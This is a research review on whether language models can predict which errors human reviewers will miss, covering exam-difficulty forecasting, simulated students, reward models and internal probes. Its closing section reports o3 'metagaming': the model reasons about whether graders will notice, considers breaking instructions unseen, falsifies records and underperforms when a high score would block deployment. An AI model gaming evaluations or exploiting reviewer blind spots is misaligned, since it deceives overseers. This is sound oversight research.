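Exam boards face a problem much like predicting which errors a reviewer will miss. Before they rely on a new question, they need to know how many students will get it wrong. They usually find this out by adding the question, unscored, to a real exam, which can take months. A language model that could predict this from the question's text would save much of that work, so researchers have tested dozens of models on the task.

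Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models rate the difficulty of 4,183 questions from four exams:

- 667 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, each with results from more than 300 medical students
- 793 reading questions from Cambridge English tests
- 1,338 reading and writing questions from the SAT, an American college admission test
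- 1,385 maths questions from the SAT

The medical and Cambridge questions have numerical difficulty scores, and the SAT questions are labelled easy, medium or hard. The scores and labels all come from real students' results.

Each model received the question with its correct answer, reasoned step by step, and gave a rating. Because it had the answer, it only had to judge how students would do. A model forecasting which of its own errors a reviewer will miss doesn't have the correct answer.

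Li and colleagues scored the ratings with Spearman's rank correlation. This puts the questions in order of the model's ratings and again in order of their real difficulty, then measures how well the two orders agree. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. As a rough guide, a model with a correlation of 0.28 would pick the harder of two random questions about 59% of the time, and one with 0.44 would do so about 65% of the time. (These conversions assume bell-shaped ratings with no ties.)

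| Model | Medical | Cambridge | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

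GPT-4.1 made the best forecasts overall. GPT-5 answered more of the exam questions correctly, averaging 95% to GPT-4.1's 91%, but was worse at predicting how students would do. Its forecasts were the best of any model's on the medical questions, while on SAT maths only the two Llama 2 models forecast worse. Larger models usually forecast better than smaller ones from the same family, though the gains seem to stop among the strongest models.

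A correlation of 0.44 may not be bad by human standards. Li and colleagues cite evidence that experts' ratings also match measured difficulty only weakly, but they did not collect human ratings of these questions.

### The curse of knowledge

The models' ratings clustered at the easy end of the scale, so the models overestimated the students. Their ratings also agreed more with one another than with the students' results, especially among the stronger models. This means the models shared some of their mistakes, since random errors would differ from model to model.

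A likely reason is that many of the questions that students found hardest were easy for the models. Among the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70% were answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. A model that answers a question easily has to judge its difficulty from visible features, such as its length or the number of steps in the solution, and every other model can see those too. Students' errors also depend on things that aren't in the question, such as what their courses covered and which diseases they tend to confuse.

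Li and colleagues also checked whether the models' own mistakes could stand in for students' mistakes. They treated the 21 models as a class of students and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in exam design:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the question is one unit harder, the chance falls to 27%. The difficulties estimated from the models' answers correlated with the students' at 0.13 on the medical questions and 0.39 on SAT maths. On all four exams, these estimates were about as good as the average model's stated ratings and worse only than those of the better models, though Li and colleagues describe them as worse than the models' stated ratings.

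### Pretending to be a weaker student

Li and colleagues told models to think like weak, average or strong students, but this typically changed their accuracy by less than a percentage point, and not always in the right direction. GPT-4o answered 95.2% of the questions correctly with no instruction and 96.0% when told to be a weak medical student.

More capable models can be worse at forecasting what people find difficult. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared simulated pupils with real ones and found that stronger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, pushed the simulated pupils' average accuracy towards 98%. A simulator that was nearly guessing, with an average of 38%, produced a spread of scores closer to that of the real pupils.

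Starting the model off with a mistake doesn't solve the problem either. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students who had given a wrong answer because of a misconception and then received feedback from a teacher. A real student should respond more to feedback that addresses the misconception, but the simulated students dropped their answers almost regardless of what the feedback was about. GPT-OSS-120B did so at least 93% of the time under every kind of feedback.

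Yet averaging each model's ratings over the different student descriptions (including no description) improved the forecasts. The average correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think this happened because averaging cancels noise, not because the models imitated students. On the SAT, averaging also breaks ties by turning three labels into a finer scale.

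Noise doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for GPT-5. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), found that telling GPT-5 to be a weak student raised its correlation on SAT-style reading and writing questions from 0.38 to 0.50 without any averaging. Telling it to be a good student lowered the correlation slightly. The weak-student instruction seems to make GPT-5's ratings less optimistic, though it may not make the model fail like a student.

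### Forecasting the models' own failures

Li and colleagues then used the difficulty ratings to predict each model's own mistakes. The average AUROC was 0.56, barely better than guessing, and GPT-5 had the highest, at 0.67.

They call this "metacognitive blindness", which is too strong, because the models were given the correct answers and asked how difficult the questions were, not how likely they themselves were to fail. A model could have good information about its own weak spots that reasonably doesn't affect a rating meant for students. The internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better, even in older models. The low scores show that a model's forecast of human difficulty carries little information about where the model itself goes wrong. Someone who wants to forecast missed errors will probably need to ask the model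 both how difficult people will find a question and how likely its own answer is to be wrong.

### Newer models

Wang and colleagues included two newer models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in their test on 217 questions. They report that, of the 65 questions students found hard, GPT-5.4 labelled three as hard and 37 as easy. It also labelled 69 of the 75 medium questions as easy. GPT-4.1, at its best settings, labelled 28 of the hard questions as hard.

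Much of this is a problem with how the models use the scale rather than how they order the items. At default settings, GPT-5.2's rank correlation was 0.48, close to GPT-4.1's 0.50. But its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.25, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4.1. This metric measures agreement on the labels themselves and penalises a two-level mistake four times as much as a one-level mistake. Someone who knew how optimistic GPT-5.2 was could correct its labels and get forecasts nearly as good as GPT-4.1's. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5's kappa fell from 0.41 with minimal reasoning to 0.20 with medium reasoning, the default.

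ConvBERT, a small language model that Wang and colleagues trained on questions with known difficulty, scored 0.63. GPT-4.1's best result was 0.58, and a simple classifier using counts of linguistic features scored 0.55. With only 217 test questions, the order of these three could easily be due to chance. Still, much simpler systems trained on about a thousand labelled questions matched or beat far more capable ones.

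Forecasting which people will fail seems harder still. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, gave 42 models the Cambridge questions and asked how well each question separates strong students from weak ones. A forecaster needs similar information to predict that a specialist will catch an error and a novice will miss it. Among questions for students at the same level, the median correlation between the models' estimates and the real figures was 0.01, and the best of 168 combinations of model and prompt reached 0.17.

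Chen and colleagues also gave some models example questions with their real difficulty figures. With four examples, GPT-5.5's correlation across all questions rose from 0.13 to 0.26, but among questions at the same exam level it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The model seems to have learned the typical difficulty at each level, but not which questions were unusually hard or easy for their level. A model shown a few past reviews might likewise learn how often reviewers miss errors in general without learning which errors they miss.

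None of these tests includes a GPT-6 model, so the results may not apply to the strongest models now in use. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that better problem-solving alone will make the forecasts accurate.

### Training on human choices

Models do better when researchers train them on records of what people did. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) reports that Scarlatos and colleagues found such training makes simulated students substantially more realistic than prompting does. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses trained models to simulate students of different abilities and reports encouraging correlations with real difficulty, but concludes that the method isn't yet reliable enough for high-stakes exams.

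The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, a model based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained the model to predict each choice. This added only 0.15% to the original model's parameter count.

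Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on people whose choices they had left out of its training. They scored each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44 (a typical probability of about 64%), the original Llama 0.58 (about 56%), and specialised psychological models 0.56 (about 57%). They also found improvements on experiments unlike those in training. On logical reasoning questions, the closest of these to an exam, the typical probability of a person's actual answer rose from about 15% to 19%.

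*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) questions what Centaur learned. Liu and Ding removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order to always choose the option "J". Centaur should have done badly without the instructions, and should have chosen "J" when told to. Instead it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding infer that it relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of choices, such as people's tendency to repeat themselves. However, it did best with the original instructions, so it must have made some use of them.

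*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that shows why such patterns can produce accurate forecasts. A player chooses between two slot machines, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 turns the odds swap, and someone who is paying attention will switch machines soon afterwards. A forecaster that always predicts "same as last time" will be right on nearly every turn except the switch, but if it plays the game itself, it will never switch. Centaur was good at predicting the next choice in this game. When it played using its own earlier choices, however, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched.

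Binz and colleagues had found more human-like behaviour when Centaur played three other games by itself. The two teams disagree about one of these games, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur explored as much as people do, while Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't respond to the number of turns as people do.

A forecast of whether a reviewer will catch an error can be useful without explaining why. The objection in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it therefore matters less for forecasting misses than it does for psychology. O'Grady (2025) reported a more relevant complaint in *Science*, that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can. Even after training on millions of human choices, it doesn't always fail where people do.

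Liu and Ding's criticism is the most serious one for predicting which errors reviewers will miss. If Centaur's accuracy comes largely from a person's previous choices, a similar forecaster would need a record of the reviewer's previous verdicts. Such a record is realistic for a bookkeeper who checks thousands of transactions, but not for someone seeing a model's work for the first time. Even with a record, the forecaster might learn only that a reviewer approves most things, and not which flaws that reviewer notices.

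### Predicting biased choices

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, tested language models' predictions about individuals without training the models on human choices. They had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot and then make a decision known to produce bias. In some cases, one option was already in place, which makes people more likely to stick with it. Before deciding, some participants answered simple yes-or-no questions, while others had to keep track of several artists' fees and ratings, each defined in terms of the last. The harder conversation strengthened some of the biases.

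The models received each person's demographic details and the conversation, and predicted the person's decision. The results were mixed, but in several cases including the conversation made the predictions significantly more accurate. The predictions also showed the same biases as people's decisions, including the effect of the harder conversation. This is encouraging because reviewers often work under a heavy load too. The GPT-4 family again did better than GPT-5.

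Pilli and Nallur point out that a model can score well on such a test by always predicting the biased choice, so they also checked whether the predictions matched how often people chose each option. Models often fail that kind of check. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested language models on nine published experiments on business decisions. The models usually reproduced the direction of the human effect but not the spread of people's responses.

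A model's own choices are also an unreliable guide to what people would do. In Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, a cue such as "this is a treat" moved all 12 models towards the more expensive of two products, as it does with people. According to the theory being tested, the cue makes people care more about quality and less about price, but only 26% of model-cue combinations showed both changes. A model can therefore match people's typical response but diverge from them when the details change. *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of simulated website users, likewise found that models tended to click where the designer intended and did not reproduce wrong turns that many real users took.

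### Reward models as forecasters

Reward models are forecasters of human approval too. A typical one learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one the raters preferred. If it scores the two responses r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the chance that people prefer the first is:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scored option. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual preferences as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on the difference between the scores.

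Only the difference between the two scores matters, so scores of 7 and 6 also give 73%. Adding 5 to every score a reward model gives for one prompt changes none of its predicted preferences, so the training data doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare. A wrong answer that scores 7 on one question therefore isn't necessarily more likely to get past a reviewer than one that scores 2 on another. To rank errors across questions, someone would have to calibrate the scores against accept-or-reject verdicts.

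Preference data also doesn't show whether a rater accepted an answer, since a rater who picks the better of two answers may think both are wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if the rejected answers in the training data are all obviously bad, the reward model may learn crude distinctions and nothing about subtle falsehoods.

Even when models predict preferences, their accuracy varies a lot. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs of responses where people had a clear favourite. A public reward model picked the favourite 57% of the time for coding and 71% for maths, where guessing would give 50%. The developers' proprietary model did so 74% and 88% of the time. The coding test had only 195 pairs, so the public model's 57% is barely distinguishable from chance.

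These figures combine right and wrong answers. As with the bookkeeping forecasts, a reward model could score well just by recognising right answers, without any information about which errors people find convincing.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) comes closer to a test on bad outputs. It compared how often people and reward models preferred responses with a deliberately added flaw, such as vagueness or unnecessary jargon. Reward models favoured vague and jargon-filled responses considerably more than people did. People chose responses that flattered the user about 50% of the time, and reward models were close to that, but general-purpose language models acting as graders chose them about 75% to 85% of the time. A forecaster built from such a grader would therefore greatly overestimate how often people choose flattering responses.

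Most of these flaws concern style, and a vague response can still be true. No published study appears to have measured how well reward models predict people's verdicts on incorrect outputs alone. Wen and colleagues found a correlation between their proxy reward and reviewers' verdicts, but it covered correct and incorrect programs together.

### From hard questions to missed errors

Some of what makes a question hard also makes errors in the answer hard to spot. A clinician who doesn't know which drug is right can't easily tell that the model has recommended the wrong one. So in subjects like medicine, where reviewers often lack some of the knowledge they need, forecasts of which questions people find difficult should help to some extent in predicting which errors reviewers will miss.

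But a student has to produce an answer, whereas a reviewer already has one to check. Few people can factorise 8,051 in their heads, but anyone who multiplies the last digits can see that 83 × 91 is wrong. Reviewers can also miss errors on easy questions, such as what a boat is made of. Most of Pang and colleagues' volunteers accepted the false claim that the boat was wooden. A forecaster that relied on the question's difficulty would get both cases wrong.

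A model's wrong answer can also persuade the reviewer. Wrong options on an exam are short and come without supporting arguments, while a model may give a page of confident reasoning for its wrong answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can make readers more confident in an answer. Two wrong answers to the same question can therefore have very different chances of getting past a reviewer, but a forecast based on the question alone has to give them the same chance.

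People's trust in a model also depends on their experience with it, which an exam question's difficulty doesn't measure. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the right answers adjusted how much they relied on a model's advice. But their reliance fell to about chance only when they were already very confident in their own answer and the feedback showed that the model was consistently unhelpful. Many real reviewers never find out which outputs were wrong, so they may go on trusting a model that keeps misleading them.

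If a model overestimates reviewers as it overestimates students, it will predict that reviewers catch errors they actually miss, and some of the outputs most in need of a second look won't get one. Developers could correct the average forecast by comparing the forecasts with some real reviewer verdicts. Correcting the ranking of errors by how likely reviewers are to miss them would take information about which errors people overlook. The exam results suggest that models have only some of this information, or at least state only some of it when asked.

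## Internal signals that separate obvious from elusive errors

A model's activations may contain information about what people find difficult that doesn't appear in its stated forecasts. Pang and colleagues tested this with errors instead of exam questions. They measured how often people caught each error, then checked whether three models processed the easily caught errors differently from the rest.

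### Sorting the errors

The pictures came from AMBER, a benchmark for testing how accurately models describe images. Pang and colleagues had a model describe each picture in great detail. To draw out more errors, they told it to make bold inferences about anything unclear and not to answer "I don't know". The final items were short descriptions, some correct and some with exactly one wrong word.

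Forty volunteers, all native Chinese speakers, judged the descriptions in online questionnaires under the 15-second limit. Five people judged each description, for a total of 4,470 responses. An error counted as caught only if the volunteer found the right word, so a volunteer couldn't do well by rejecting everything.

The label depended on how many volunteers found the wrong word:

| Volunteers who found it | Label |
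|---|---|
| 4 or 5 of 5 | Obvious |
| 3 of 5, with a median response time over 12 seconds | Elusive |
| 3 of 5, with a faster median | Neutral |
| 0, 1 or 2 of 5 | Elusive |

Pang and colleagues dropped the neutral errors, which left 351 obvious errors, 219 elusive errors and 689 correct descriptions.

Labels based on five judgments are noisy. An error that 60% of people would catch has a 34% chance of being labeled obvious, meaning at least four of five volunteers catch it, and a 32% chance of being labeled elusive, meaning at most two do. The labels are more reliable at the extremes. For example, an error that 90% of people would catch has a 92% chance of being labeled obvious.

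The totals also don't quite match. At five responses each, 4,470 responses would cover 894 descriptions, but the final dataset has 1,259. The volunteers may never have judged many of the correct descriptions, and the paper gives no false alarm rate.

### Computing and removing a direction

The three models were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, all fairly small open models that accept both pictures and text. Pang and colleagues showed each model a picture and a description and asked whether they matched. The model could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain".

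They then looked for a direction in the activations for each type of error:

1. They ran the model on the training examples and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it answered. They did this at every layer, the successive stages in which a model processes its input.
2. They averaged the activations for the elusive errors and subtracted the average for the correct descriptions. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and position. They did the same for the obvious errors.
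3. They tried removing each candidate on a separate set of examples. For each type of error, they kept the one that most reduced the model's wrong answers without changing its answers on correct descriptions too much.

To remove a direction, they changed the activations x to:

x′ = x − α(r̂ · x)r̂

Here r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, r̂ · x measures how far the activations point along it, and α sets how much of that component to remove. The chosen values of α were between 0.7 and 0.9.

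Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (5, 3) for elusive errors and (2, 3) for correct descriptions. The difference is (3, 0), so r̂ is (1, 0). If a new description produces activations of (4, 1), removing the direction with α = 0.8 changes them to (0.8, 1). Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, and Pang and colleagues applied this removal at all layers.

Subtracting this component can help a model spot errors, even though errors and correct descriptions differ on it. This benefit isn't guaranteed, and Pang and colleagues saw it partly because they selected directions that helped. The subtraction may help because the component makes the model more inclined to accept what it reads.

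### Matched and mismatched effects

Pang and colleagues measured the probability that each model gave to the wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points this changed by on test examples:

| Model | Direction removed | Obvious errors | Elusive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Obvious | −32.1 | −25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Elusive | −19.6 | −16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Obvious | −8.1 | −4.8 |
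| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Elusive | −17.4 | −15.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Obvious | −35.3 | −26.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | Elusive | −17.5 | −19.4 |

At these settings, the obvious direction worked better on both types of error for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA, and the elusive direction worked better on both for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These results contradict their conclusion that each direction works best on the matching type of error. The matching direction did better in three of the six comparisons, as you would expect if one direction were stronger overall on each model.

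There is some support for the weaker claim that each direction does relatively better on its own type of error. On LLaVA, the obvious direction led the elusive one by about 18 points on obvious errors but only 7 on elusive errors. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it led by 12.5 points on obvious errors and 8.4 on elusive errors. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the elusive direction led by 10.3 points on elusive errors and 9.4 on obvious errors. All three results fit the claim, but the difference on Qwen2.5-VL-7B is only about one point, and the test set contained only about 55 elusive errors.

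Pang and colleagues got better evidence by varying the strength of the removal. When removing either direction reduced wrong answers on obvious errors by similar amounts, removing the elusive direction reduced wrong answers on elusive errors considerably more. This comparison is fairer because neither direction has a stronger effect overall.

On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, at least four fifths of the probability taken from the wrong answer went to "Uncertain", while on the other two models nearly all of it went to the right answer. Removing the elusive direction also lowered all three models' accuracy on correct descriptions by 1.8 to 3.7 points, so part of its benefit may have come from making the models more likely to reject any description. Removing either direction did little damage to general image understanding, with no model losing more than 2.2 points on two broader tests.

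In one example from Pang and colleagues, a description said that someone was wearing a black beret, when the hat was a black knit cap. LLaVA accepted the description at first and still accepted it after the researchers removed the obvious direction, but rejected it after they removed the elusive one.

On the two larger models, removing a mixture of the directions worked better than removing either one alone. The directions may capture different things that both matter. They may also be noisy estimates of a single underlying direction, since each comes from a few hundred examples at most, and averaging two such estimates would produce the same result. The two directions become more similar in the later layers, which fits the second explanation, and Pang and colleagues selected all their directions from between 64% and 81% of the way through the models.

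### Explanations that don't involve people

Even if the two directions are distinct, they may reflect only the kind of error and contain no information about people. The obvious errors mostly concern the whole scene, such as an object that isn't there, while the elusive ones mostly concern materials, other fine details and the relations between nearby objects. A model might well process these two kinds of error differently. If Pang and colleagues had sorted the errors this way themselves, without any volunteers, they might have found much the same directions.

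To rule this out, researchers could compare errors that people caught with errors of the same kind that they missed, such as false claims about materials. If the activations still differed, the kind of error could not be the whole explanation.

The directions might also reflect the model's own difficulty. Telling a beret from a knit cap is hard for a person in a hurry, and probably for a small model too. The elusive direction might then capture how weakly the model detects a mismatch. This would help forecast misses when people and models struggle with the same details, but would make forecasts misleading when they struggle with different ones.

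A forecaster could still use either kind of signal. Pang and colleagues tested what happens when they remove the directions, but they don't report how well the activations predict whether people will miss a new error. They have released their dataset, so someone could check this fairly easily by running a model on errors held out of the training examples, measuring how far its activations point along the elusive direction compared with the obvious one, and calculating the AUROC against the volunteers' verdicts.

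Even a good score would apply only to a narrow set of errors. Each was a single wrong word in a short statement, and many came from a prompt that pushed a model to guess. Ordinary answers also contain reasoning errors, missing caveats and mistakes spread over several sentences. The models also judged descriptions supplied to them, so the experiment doesn't show what happens inside a model while it makes its own errors.

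The models' prompt didn't mention a reviewer or a time limit either. More time would probably have made some elusive errors obvious to the volunteers without changing the models' activations. At best, the directions could show how hard an error is to see in general.

### Probes for human difficulty

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models represent how difficult a problem is for humans separately from how difficult it is for the models themselves. The study used nearly 3,800 problems from American school mathematics competitions, each with a difficulty score calculated from students' results. It also measured how often each model succeeded over several attempts at every problem.

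They then trained two sets of linear probes on the activations that the model produced after reading a problem but before writing anything. One set predicted how difficult students found the problem, and the other predicted the model's own success rate. These are the rank correlations between the predictions and the real figures:

| Model | Students' difficulty | Model's own success |
|---|---|---|
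| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.40 |

The probes for students' difficulty did far better than the stated forecasts in the exam studies, where the best model averaged 0.44, but the comparison isn't fair because the problems were different and the probes were trained on 640 problems with known difficulty. A simple predictor that used only the problems' wording, without a language model, reached 0.72 to 0.74. The activations therefore added some information, but most of the ranking could be predicted from the wording alone. Problem length predicted difficulty poorly, with a correlation of 0.15.

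Probes that predicted GPT-OSS-20B's success got worse as the model reasoned for longer. Some of this decline may be due to measurement, because the researchers gave the model only five attempts per problem, and a model that solves nearly everything leaves little variation to predict. But they found a similar decline on other maths problems, where the probe had to predict only whether the model's most common answer out of five would be right. Between low and high reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network recovered most of the loss, reaching 0.76 at high reasoning, so much of the information was still there but a linear probe couldn't extract it.

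GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour also showed that difficulty for students differed from difficulty for the model. It wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. But the probe for its own success predicted its failures better than the students' difficulty scores did.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), suggests that models use this information. Human difficulty was easy to read from the activations of 60 models, and easier in larger ones. Difficulty scores based on language models' results were much harder to read. Pushing a small maths model's activations towards "easier" made it solve more problems and write shorter answers, and pushing them the other way had the opposite effect.

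One could try to predict which errors reviewers will miss by combining the two probes. The probe for the model's own errors is clearly the weaker one, and the failure of the probe that Wen and colleagues tried after RLHF supports this. The probe for human difficulty is limited because it concerns students solving problems rather than reviewers checking solutions. No published study appears to have tested whether such a probe can rank errors by how often reviewers miss them.

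### Simple cues that a forecast must beat

Any prediction that reviewers will miss an error, whether from the model or a probe, should be more accurate than one based only on features visible in the output.

Length is the easiest to measure. Steyvers and colleagues tested its effect by comparing explanations with a typical length of 64 to 115 words, shorter ones of 24 to 34 words, and bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but their average AUROC was no higher for the long explanations (0.54) than for the bare statements (0.57).

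People also trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure", and they trusted "I am sure" the most. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the responses where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had less success with the same idea. They rewrote a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain and had other language models judge whether each answer was correct. This barely helped, and rewriting either all of the answers or none usually worked best. The results may differ because Steyvers and colleagues used human readers instead of models. They also chose questions that spread the model's confidence fairly evenly, which would make confidence more informative than it is in an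 ordinary set of questions.

A forecaster could also use the kind of error to predict whether reviewers will miss it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's reasoning about a moral question and asked whether it contained an error. One person judged each explanation. People flagged 39% of explanations with a missing step, 66% of those with an invented detail, 69% of those with a contradiction, and 16% of those with no error.

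If the three kinds of error are equally common, a forecaster that knows only the kind of error would get an AUROC of about 0.64 on these figures. Six vision-language models were also worst at detecting missing steps, so a model could rank the three kinds correctly here by predicting that people have trouble with the same errors it does. This wouldn't always work, because the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

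In the same experiment, people flagged 50.4% of explanations with a hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral tone and 40.5% with a confident tone. These figures appear to include explanations without errors, so part of the difference may come from false alarms.

The size of an error helps predict whether reviewers will miss it about as much as its kind does. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer general-knowledge questions truthfully and then write versions with minor and major fabrications. The 419 participants rated 29% of the minor fabrications and 53% of the major ones as inaccurate. With equal numbers of each, a forecast based on size alone would have an AUROC of about 0.63. A general warning that answers might be inaccurate raised detection from 25% to 32% for minor fabrications and from 48% to 57% for major ones, without reducing trust in the true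 answers. Knowing whether the reviewer had seen a warning would therefore also improve the forecast.

The role of fluency is less clear. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recorded the electrical brain activity of 27 people as they checked descriptions of pictures. Each person looked at a picture for six seconds and then read a sentence about it one word at a time. When people caught a wrong word, their brain activity differed from their response to correct words, but the researchers found no significant difference when people missed the error. The researchers suggest that fluent, coherent sentences fail to trigger people's usual checking, but they didn't vary how fluent the sentences were.

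The recordings are also weaker evidence about missed errors than they first appear. A classifier could tell caught errors from correct words with an AUROC of up to 0.94, but it was near chance at telling missed errors from correct words. If the brain responded to missed errors as it does to correct words, the classifier should also have been good at telling caught errors from missed ones, but it was near chance at that too. The classifier probably had too few missed errors to learn from, since each person missed only about seven.

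These pictures also came from AMBER. People caught 86% of errors about attributes, 89% of errors about objects and 91% of errors about relations, and these differences weren't significant, although Pang and colleagues describe attribute errors as typically elusive. The researchers had picked sentences with clear errors, which probably made the errors easier to catch, and the longer look at each picture may also have helped. A forecaster that had learned from the 15-second test to expect people to overlook details would have predicted far too many misses here.

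Fluency may also become less useful as a cue when training makes every answer fluent, because it can't help to rank wrong answers that all read equally well. Zhu, Truong and colleagues studied wrong answers to primary-school maths problems that a language-model rater had accepted before seeing the explanation. When shown explanations from one small model, raters caught 72% of these errors if the model had not yet been trained on preferences and 60% if it had. The researchers suspect that the training polished the explanations of wrong answers and removed signs of error. They checked their raters against 19 students on only 40 problems, so the size of the effect on people is uncertain.

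## Models that reason about what a grader will notice

Most recent models write out their reasoning before answering, in a chain of thought that developers can read. In some of these, the model reasons about what a grader will check and whether the grader will notice a flaw. This is more direct evidence of what information a model has about its reviewers than difficulty ratings or probes provide. However, the graders are mostly programs or other models rather than people, and developers have rarely compared the model's predictions with what the grader did.

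### Metagaming in o3

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in front of it. In tabletop games, the word means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model is metagaming if, for example, it reasons about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. Reasoning about grading doesn't count if the task describes all of the grading.

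By Schoen and Nitishinskaya's definition, a model can be metagaming even if its reasoning about the test or the grader is wrong. Suppose researchers test whether a model will refuse a dangerous instruction. The model may correctly recognise an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obedience rather than refusal.

They studied OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning on capability tasks, before any safety training, and used an automated monitor to look for metagaming in its chains of thought. They report two measures that are easy to confuse:

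- The narrower one counts only cases where the model mentions that it is in an alignment test. On alignment tests, this rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training. On capability tests, it stayed at zero.
- The broader one counts all metagaming. It rose on both kinds of test and reached much higher levels, such as 62.1% on one coding task.

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a test where the model could falsify a plant's records, metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length. Incentives mattered more. The model's reasoning about being evaluated increased during training when researchers told it that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they told it that a low score would.

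o3 doesn't seem to have become better at recognising tests, only more inclined to think about them. When researchers asked it directly, its ability to distinguish tests from real use did not improve significantly over the same training.

The model's guesses about oversight were often inconsistent. In one transcript, it had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It first suggested that nobody could know if it did, then said that someone could see the code run, and finally decided to follow the instructions. In another, it concluded that nobody could check its answers and then worried about a hidden evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also quote the independent evaluator METR, which found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised an evaluation correctly but attributed it to the wrong organisation. This may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use the name "Redwood" for almost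 anything to do with AI safety.

The grader in these alignment tests was whatever scoring the researchers used to decide whether the model had misbehaved. They did not compare the model's guesses about that scoring with the results. They offer a fairly innocent interpretation, that reasoning about feedback is useful in many tasks and harmless in itself. They found no sign that the model had adopted a malicious persona, and successful cheating remained very rare in training.

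The training that followed, before o3's release, had mixed effects:

| Test | Metagaming | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that no one could complete | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Temptation to falsify records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Exam where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

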